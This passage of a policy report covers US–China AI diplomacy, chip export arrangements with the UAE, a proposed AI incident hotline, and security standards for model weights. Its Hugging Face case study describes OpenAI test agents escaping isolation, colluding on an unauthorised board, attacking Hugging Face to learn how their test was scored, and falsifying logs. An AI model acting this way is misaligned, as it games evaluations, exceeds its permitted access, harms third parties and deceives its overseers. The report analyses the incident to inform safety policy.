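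### Chips and models in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates gets American chips on different terms. Its leading AI company, G42, used to have close ties to Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Under pressure from Washington, G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

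Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement alongside the investment. Despite its name, the agreement was between the two companies, which gave both governments assurances about security and responsible use. They published a general description of the agreement but not the text, and most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from an interview Smith gave to Reuters in May 2024. G42 had to check who its customers were and keep Chinese companies from using Microsoft's technology to train models. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than having to rely on Emirati courts.

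Smith also thought Microsoft might later move model weights to the Emirates. He admitted the technology to keep weights encrypted while a model runs was at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre for the chips and weights, with its own restrictions on who could enter.

The governments became more directly involved in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the United States and the UAE announced a partnership on AI and a very large data-centre campus. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that American companies would run the data centres and said the agreement contained strong guarantees against diversion. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed licences for chips equivalent to about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. It was using the chips to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The Commerce Department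 then allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in detail.

| | H200s licensed for China | American chips in the Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | The Chinese buyer, which must screen its users | Microsoft for the chips it runs; G42 for its own, under American licences |
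| Who checks | An American laboratory before export; after that, American officials need Chinese consent to visit | Microsoft under its contract with G42; the Commerce Department through reports under the licences |
| What is public | The conditions in full | The purpose and approximate numbers, but few of the security terms |

The clearest difference is that an American company, Microsoft, runs the machines in the Emirates. It can see who uses them, cut off a customer and update the defences, and it answers to American law. The Emirates still control the building, its power supply and the local police. If the two governments fell out, the Emirates could seize the chips, but they would lose access to new ones and to Microsoft's software. The November 2026 rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates, so Washington keeps its leverage over new chip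 exports.

These arrangements show that a government will accept extensive foreign control over equipment on its own soil if it wants the equipment enough. The Emirates have no comparable chips of their own and depend on the United States for much of their defence. China, however, makes its own AI chips and fears being cut off by a foreign supplier. No Chinese government would let Microsoft decide who may use its most important computers, and Washington would not want Microsoft to put its best models on them.

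The security terms are also meant to keep out China, not the Emirates. The Emirates deal with both powers, and one condition for getting American chips was that G42 give up Chinese partners. The terms therefore unite two partners against a third country, rather than providing joint safeguards between rivals. The Emirates accepted no limit on AI in return, since the purpose was to build more of it. How well the security works is unknown, because neither government has published an independent inspection.

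### What both buyer and seller could accept

China gains nothing from a check whose purpose is to keep chips out of China. For chips that the United States lets China buy, the United States would learn little from a timed signal, because the signal only places a chip somewhere within a circle 1,000 km across, which could contain both a university and an army laboratory. A check accurate enough to distinguish them would give the United States something close to a map of China's computing power, which would be useful for sabotage.

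A location check could collect much less data. A landmark server could report only whether a chip had answered quickly enough, without disclosing the exact timings, much like the information barrier that gave inspectors a red or green light. Fleet Intelligence is partly open to inspection. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the software on customers' servers as open-source and read-only, so customers can confirm that it changes nothing. But it sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, and an American court or agency could compel Nvidia to hand them over. Customers also can't tell from the open code what the chip's own firmware does, or what a future update might add. Using servers run by a neutral country would help protect the data from American demands, but it wouldn't help customers check the firmware or future updates.

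The hardest conflict is over whether the buyer can open the chip. The seller wants the hardware to resist opening so that the buyer can't extract its key, while the buyer wants to open it to check that it contains nothing else. American and Russian engineers had the same problem with their plutonium detectors, and let inspectors choose duplicates at random to take apart. A chip buyer could do the same, though a modern chip is far harder to examine than a detector built from simple parts. Tee and Happel's chip fingerprints might also help, since a check that relied on a chip's natural peculiarities would need less secret circuitry.

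A buyer would also need a guarantee that the seller could not use the location check to shut down the chips. The Chip Security Act does not provide one, and Foster's licensing plan would instead build in a way to disable chips. Congress could forbid chipmakers to include remote shutdown in exported chips, but the United States would then be unable to disable stolen ones, and China would still have to trust that the chipmakers had complied.

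The buyer's best reason to accept location checks would be that it benefits from them too. IAPS points out that they could help find stolen or missing chips, which an honest owner would also want. China might benefit more from a reciprocal scheme in which both countries registered their chips and could check each other's. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most included a registry of chip locations. Such a registry would start with large gaps. They cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

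## The official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

A chip registry that both countries could check would require an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, which so far have mainly agreed to continue talks. Their leaders first endorsed official talks on AI risks in November 2023. Three years later, the governments have a named dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, but they have made no known commitment to jointly protect model weights or compute, or to slow AI development.

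The two governments usually publish separate accounts of their meetings, called readouts, instead of a joint text. The same point appearing in both readouts is good evidence of an agreement. One government's claim may well be true without that confirmation, but the other government can later deny it.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Both governments said they had agreed to hold official talks on AI, and the White House added that the talks would address the risks of advanced systems. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two presidents would promise to keep AI out of armed drones and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government's summary of the meeting included that promise.

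Officials held the talks once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. Both sides called the discussion constructive and said they had exchanged views on managing risk. The Americans said they had also raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. A veteran American diplomat, writing in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed over unrelated issues.

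Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two men had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two governments have come to a shared written limit on AI. It is narrow because each military can still use AI in the early-warning and intelligence systems that a president would rely on to know whether an attack was under way. It includes no way to check compliance, and it required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

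The talks then stopped. In 2026, an article published by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing called it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI.

### Beijing and New York

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and both sides said that he and Xi had discussed AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention the planned talks. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Malay Mail, 2026). *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives Guo's remarks in two sentences, with no date or agenda for the talks.

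Both governments confirmed that they would hold talks on AI, but said little about the subject. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that the governments meant different things by "strategic stability", the phrase both used for their new relationship. Washington emphasised deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine. Fudan CGAIG, a research centre in Shanghai, had asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. Judging by what the governments announced, it achieved only the procedural breakthrough.

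The preparations showed how little the two sides trusted each other. In July, the month of the American complaints in Chengdu, Reuters reported that the first AI talks under Trump would take place in September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, Asia Times (2026) reports. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

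On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade. Xinhua's report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which shows only that the subject came up. The meeting was probably the first official exchange on AI since Geneva, because both governments referred a few days later to the "next" one. It also gave responsibility for the AI talks to the officials who negotiate tariffs. They have easy access to both leaders, but a quarrel over trade could now disrupt the AI talks more easily.

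### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The American list appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces. The Chinese list appears in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

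| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
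| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

The two versions match on substance, so there is little doubt that the governments agreed to a dialogue and a channel. They differ most in terminology. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump uses it for AI in general because he dislikes the word AI. An "SI incident" therefore presumably means an "AI incident", but the two governments should not have to guess what an emergency channel covers.

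Neither version defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted by the news agency AFP, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

The Chinese ministry also reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Its statement about the memorandum does not mention AI, but if an AI system caused an accident between warships, the first call might go over the military line. The two governments would have to decide in advance which channel to use.

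### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that he did not say whether the channel was operational.

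Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that the two sides announced no major breakthrough. The White House had not yet released a readout when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* just after the summit.

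The American account therefore comes from interviews and remarks to the press. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

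If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders went well beyond what was agreed in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima point in their written accounts, while Xi's reported words about human control could cover almost anything. "Involved" is also a loose standard. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a machine's advice is involved in each decision but may have little control over any of them. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards would be positive. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech news report.

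It is unclear whether officials also held a session of the new dialogue that month. Both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Nothing in the accounts of the summit indicates that the incident channel is working. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Florida in December, where the two sides could take up the channel again.

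### What an incident channel needs

Weeks after the Geneva meeting, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a direct line for AI accidents, citing as a precedent the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 for a similar purpose. If AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Chinese infrastructure from American servers, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether the US government had sent them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government could currently reassure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

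Governments owned the missiles in 1963, but private companies run the most advanced AI models, and a government can't warn anyone about an accident that a company hasn't reported to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly meet this need. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the rule covers network failures and attacks in general.

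The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would catch more accidents early, but it would also force each side to disclose more of its companies' failures and could produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them.

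Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction affects who needs to respond. Engineers can deal with most accidents between themselves, but Sisson thinks anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. They would have to answer questions at night and understand a company's report well enough to tell a real danger from a harmless fault.

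Triolo also thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that expects its rival to exploit the details of an alert will send fewer alerts, or send them too late to help. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a short standard form for the first message and deciding later whether to share more.

A channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings on a narrow subject, so that the two sides are in the habit of talking before a crisis. Their proposal is modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which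 the two navies and air forces discuss safety at sea. Political disputes can still interrupt such meetings, and China cancelled a round of them in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The meetings did resume in 2024, however, whereas the Geneva talks under Biden did not.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

Such a channel would have had to handle incidents like the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have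 been to learn how the test's scoring worked. VOA reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. The right-hand column presents a hypothetical case in which the victim was a Chinese company.

| Date | What happened | What a channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No warning, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack |
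| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | A question from Beijing: is this yours? |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | A first American alert: whose system it was, what it attacked and whether it was still running |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | A fuller explanation of the cause and the repairs |

For a week after the attack ended, the US government could not have given Beijing a correct explanation, however good the communication line between them. If Beijing had asked on 16 July, American officials might have replied in good faith that the United States was not involved, then had to correct themselves four days later. It would have been better to reply that they were asking the AI companies and would report by a set time. To make that promise, officials would need the power to make the companies check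 their systems immediately. A rule that lets a company take 15 days would be far too slow, and even a one-hour rule does not help until the company notices.

The case also shows the disagreement about thresholds. Hugging Face is an American company, so under Triolo's trigger ("in either country") Washington would have had to tell Beijing about an intrusion at home. Under Chan's, it might not have had to, because nobody has reported serious physical or economic damage. China would have had good reason to want to know, since its developers publish models on Hugging Face and an intruder could in principle have tampered with them. Australia has already reported a breach across a border, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. If Washington explained such a breach, an ally would be much less likely than China to take it for an attack.

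A useful first alert could leave out most of the secrets, such as which flaw the agents had used to escape, how OpenAI had built its test environment and how well the model scored at hacking. Beijing would need the times of the attack, the internet addresses it came from and the systems it reached, so that its engineers could shut out any remaining agents. However, an alert with so few details would be easy to fake. A state that had attacked deliberately could blame a runaway model, so the victim would want evidence such as logs and records of the agents' reasoning. Those are among a developer's most sensitive records, and in this case the agents had falsified some of the logs.

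An independent investigation like METR's helps make an account credible, but METR is American, and its report came six weeks after the attack. The channel would therefore work best for accidents that both governments would rather not treat as attacks, and would do little to calm a government that already believed the other had attacked it.

### What the talks leave out

The subjects on record are incidents, testing models before release, human control, and a general exchange of views on risks and benefits. The September texts do not cover protecting weights or data centres, stealing or sabotaging them, or how much compute developers may use, and they do not create inspections.

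The channel could cover the security of model weights if the two governments counted a stolen model as an incident. If a criminal gang stole a dangerous model, its developer would have good reason to want the other country's police to look for it. But Washington might suspect that Beijing was behind the theft and, if it was right, Beijing would learn from an alert that the theft had been noticed. Even if a gang was responsible, a rival intelligence service would learn from the alert that there was a stolen copy of a leading model worth finding. So each government would probably use the channel for runaway models long before it used it for stolen ones.

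Exchanges on testing come closer to joint safeguarding because they could help both countries' developers notice earlier that a model is likely to escape or to help someone build a weapon. Bessent spoke of practices, which suggests procedures, such as rules on when to test and who decides on a release. RAND considers such procedures safer to share than the tests themselves. However, sharing a procedure does not show whether anyone follows it, and nobody has announced joint testing.

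The prospects for a slowdown are worse. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. At the White House on 20 November, he suggested that the two countries could build safeguards together but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing quoted in the same article, concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump's words support that reading, which gives Chinese officials a reason to be wary, because a safety regime that locked in the current balance would favor the country that is ahead.

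### How much the talks should attempt

Most specialists outside government want the talks to continue, but disagree about how far they should go. Jake Sullivan, who worked to keep the American lead in AI as Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that such intense competition makes diplomacy essential. After Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model raised security concerns, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that officials should build a common understanding of AI before trying to negotiate specific outcomes. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

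Such a modest exchange would be hard for either side to exploit, because it consists of opinions and general methods. But the two sides could also hold it without learning anything. The Geneva meeting was also an exchange of views, and it had no follow-up for more than two years. A better test of progress would be whether officials produce something engineers can use, such as an agreed definition of an incident.

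Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), favours a shared vocabulary of AI risk that would not require either country to share its models' weights. CICIR is a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, so his position may reflect what Chinese security officials would tolerate. The two governments need such a vocabulary because they have not even agreed on a name for the technology. Sharing terms is easy and reveals almost nothing, as was true of the American speech about weapon locks in 1962. But the speech concerned a device that another state could build on its own, whereas a glossary would leave all of the engineering still to do.

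Experts have started on this work unofficially. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security since 2019 and have compiled a glossary of terms. They have also worked on the danger from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs that might use AI for attacks. This is a sensible subject for rivals because they can discuss it without describing their own military AI. The two sides could also get early practice with the incident channel by sharing warnings about a gang that both police forces want to catch. But state and non-state actors are often hard to tell apart, because some hackers work both for a government and for themselves.

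The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted a wider agenda. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to discuss pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast the leading developers make their models more powerful. It also proposed that they find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The think tank hoped this would create room to keep AI under human control despite the competition. The case for raising pacing early is that no government will slow down alone if it expects its rival to catch up, and talking would at least show whether the other side was interested. But a promise to slow down would need a way to check what happens in data centres, which the present talks do not provide.

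*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington free-market think tank R Street, accepts crisis channels and talks about military AI because neither would constrain American developers. It warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, since other countries could use American restraint to catch up, and notes that the naval treaty of 1922 and the ban on biological weapons also began with talks. Those precedents are a weak argument against these talks. The two governments took almost three years to move from agreeing to hold a dialogue to agreeing to establish one, so officials would have plenty of time to notice a drift. R Street's concern about one-sided restraint is more serious, but it applies to limits that nobody can verify, and supporters of pacing could share it.

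Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspects that the limited results of the September summit are close to the most the relationship can accommodate, because China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Chan agrees that a grand bargain or treaty is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, but he sees an opportunity for talks because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead and can therefore approve them more easily.

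The record fits McGuire's view so far. The two governments have agreed on things that did not affect their AI programmes. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi still met Trump at the airport, and the Chinese readout of their talks did not mention chips.

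## A proposal for shared standards to protect model weights

The official talks have so far left out the security of model weights. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues suggested, in one paragraph of a longer paper, that countries could develop common technical standards for protecting weights while each kept its actual defences secret. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly taken up the suggestion. In March 2026, a group of security specialists published a draft standard for the highest level of protection, which gives a concrete basis for judging what a rival would learn from a shared standard.

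### What the countries would work on

The proposal includes joint research on cryptography for very large files of weights. Encryption works well for a file on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief with access to the machine can copy them then. Bucknall and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Outsiders could use these proofs to check a developer's claims, such as that an answer came from a particular model, without getting a copy of the weights that someone could steal from them. The proofs don't stop theft by themselves, and they are still very slow for large models.

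The countries could also agree on an interface for hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which banks keep their cryptographic keys. A computer sends the device a document to sign and gets back the signature, but never the key. A module for AI would similarly hold a model's weights, taking in questions and sending out answers without releasing the weights. The interface is the list of commands the module accepts and the format of its replies, so the countries could agree on it and still build their own modules.

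The last part is a way for a third party to confirm that a developer protects its weights properly without getting access to them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors check that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The proposal's precedent is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through which countries have agreed on cryptographic standards while keeping their own implementations secure. One of the ISO standards the proposal cites sets requirements for cryptographic modules, and the US government's standard for such modules, FIPS 140-3, builds on it.

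### Where the risks lie

Bucknall and colleagues count weight standards among "protocols", which they consider one of the easier areas for rivals to work on. Their main reason is that a protocol writes down what all sides already know, so nobody has to reveal anything new. That is true of a checklist of good practice. But joint research on cryptography is supposed to discover something new, and a third-party check of a developer's defences is really a form of verification, which has its own risks. They do not rate the three parts of the proposal separately, but their four risks bear on each part differently:

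| Risk | Cryptographic protocols | Module interfaces | Third-party checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI in general | Low, since encryption doesn't make a model more capable | Low, unless the countries also design the fast chip inside the module | Low, since a check only confirms a claim |
| Advancing the rival's AI | Low | Low for the commands, high for the chip | Low, unless the checker sees how the developer runs its models |
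| Exposing secrets | Low if the research is public | Moderate, because testing may require details of existing chips | High, because the checker sees the defences |
| Enabling harm | A partner could plant a weakness in the method | A partner could plant a weakness in the design | A checker could look for ways to break in; a hidden flaw in the check could let a cheat pass |

A planted weakness in a shared standard is a realistic fear. American and ISO standards both used to include Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had built a secret way into it, and the American standards body then withdrew the generator. The episode would give Beijing good reason to distrust any method that American experts proposed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in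 the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The same approach would suit cryptography, where outside researchers had pointed out the possible weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG years before the leak.

States and companies also use standards to win markets. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors pushed through standards that suited them at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. World trade rules favour international standards over national ones, which helped China justify imposing these standards on foreign companies operating in the country. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception. Still, an interface for AI modules would affect which chips the modules could contain, so Nvidia and Huawei would both have a large stake in the details.

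Third-party checks are the hardest part because inspectors have to examine the measures a developer uses to keep thieves out, and revealing those measures could make them easier to defeat. Nuclear inspections have less of this problem because inspectors mostly count and weigh material.

### Inside a weight enclave

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* illustrates how much a common standard might have to cover. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI developers. The task force designed the standard to withstand an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to reach this level within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates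 on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

The developer keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that hold the weights of the most capable models. The developer trains, runs and adjusts these models inside an enclave. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so a spy who gets a program onto the wider network can't run it inside an enclave. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run outside the enclaves.

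Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network cable may connect it directly to another enclave. Staff must use encrypted disks to carry out any data that exceeds the enclave's outbound transfer limit. Elsewhere on the secure network, traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product alone would not expose the traffic. Shielded racks keep the machines from leaking information through radio emissions. Nobody may be alone in the secure areas.

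These rules would be expensive to follow, and the task force admits that they might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which developers increasingly want to do. One idea, which it calls speculative, is to carry updates between sites on disks once a day. The task force is also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and it considers the best available defences against poisoned training data insufficient against a sophisticated attacker.

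The hardware isn't ready either. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection that isolates a model from the rest of the computer depends partly on the main processor. Commercial systems of this kind also aren't designed to withstand physical attacks on the chip. The standard cites Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, as a promising way to remove the dependence on the main processor. So a standard meant largely for American developers already draws on published research about Chinese hardware, without any agreement between governments.

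### How long it takes to copy a model

The limit on outgoing data is the simplest idea in the standard. A device at the edge of the enclave restricts how fast data can leave, and no software can raise the limit. The time a thief needs is

T = P × b / r

where P is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), b is the number of bytes used to store each one, and r is the limit in bytes per second. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte. At one megabyte per second, copying it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

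The standard gives no figure for the limit. Each developer is supposed to set one, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so that copying takes too long to be feasible. The result depends heavily on circumstances:

| Case | Time to copy |
|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, one byte each, 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 5.8 days |
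| Two trillion parameters, one byte each | 23 days |
| One trillion parameters, with a different tenth taken from each of ten enclaves | 28 hours |
| One trillion parameters, limit lowered to 32 kilobytes per second | About a year |

A limit that looks safe for one enclave can therefore be much too high for a developer that runs copies of its model at ten sites. The figures also assume that the thief can use the whole connection, but in practice he would have to hide among legitimate traffic. If he could use only 1 per cent of a one-megabyte-per-second limit undetected, the terabyte would take him more than three years. This is why the standard also requires developers to monitor how much data leaves and to look for data hidden in innocent-looking messages.

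A tighter limit on outgoing data reduces how much output the developer can deliver. A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so one megabyte per second allows about 250,000 tokens per second, enough for thousands of people or AI agents at once. At 32 kilobytes per second, that falls to about 8,000. Developers can send less data by keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only its conclusions. The standard acknowledges that limiting outgoing data protects the weights only while they are much larger than the outputs the developer needs.

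For rivals, this device is probably the closest AI equivalent to the simple weapon lock that an American official described publicly in 1962. One country can explain it in a few sentences without revealing anything about anyone's models, and the other country's engineers can build it from their own parts. But, as with the lock, the country that shares the idea can't tell whether the other has used it.

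Checking compliance with the standards would be harder than sharing them. An inspector would have to see how the building is laid out to be sure that no other cable leaves the enclave. The value of the limit would also reveal something about the model's size. Suppose two countries agree that copying a model must take at least 100 days, and an inspector finds a limit of 200 kilobytes per second. If the developer is obeying the rule, its model must take up at least 1.7 terabytes. An information barrier like the one for plutonium could avoid revealing this by reporting only whether the copying time was long enough.

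### Sealing the weights in hardware

An enclave still leaves the weights in ordinary computers that run a great deal of software. *AI Security Priorities* describes a more radical design, the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Before loading the weights, the developer asks the module for a cryptographic proof that it is genuine and correctly configured.
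2. The weights go into a memory that can be written only once.
3. A user's question goes into a separate memory. Fixed circuits run the model on it. The module has no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights.
4. Only the answer comes out, perhaps with small random changes or without the probabilities of other possible answers, because those details would help someone reconstruct the model.
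5. A separate monitor checks that the chip performs only permitted operations. If someone tries to open the case, the module can erase its contents.

Developers can already buy chips with trusted execution environments, protected areas that use encryption to hide data from the rest of the computer. These environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A sealed module would have far fewer parts to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some attacks are impossible.

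Nobody has built such a module. Today's hardware security modules contain fairly simple circuits, while this design puts an entire AI chip inside the case. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by a top state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away. More than 20 leaders in industry, government and research took part in the study behind *AI Security Priorities*, and they ranked the module eighth in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. Two of them, Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo, also contributed to the SL5 standard, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of this kind of security.

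Only some of this work would be suitable for rivals to share. The list of commands is fairly harmless because it describes what the module does without explaining how. Helping to design the chip would be more sensitive for Washington, which restricts China's access to fast AI chips. The methods for resisting physical attack are sensitive too. They rely on the kind of practical know-how that, according to Ding's theory, experts can pass on safely only after working together for some time, and an engineer who knows how one side detects tampering can more easily defeat that detection.

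Another problem is that whoever controls the keys that the modules use to prove their identity can make a fake module look genuine. In today's protected chips, the manufacturer controls these keys by default. A Chinese developer would not want to rely on an American company, and American inspectors could not rely on proofs from a module whose keys Beijing controlled. Each country can protect its own weights with its own keys. But if the modules are meant to show a rival that a developer keeps its weights under control, both countries have to trust the same device, as they would with jointly monitored data centres.

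Neither an enclave nor a sealed module would stop distillation, because both have to output answers. *AI Security Priorities* calls this an open problem for many uses.

### The cost of a rival with better security

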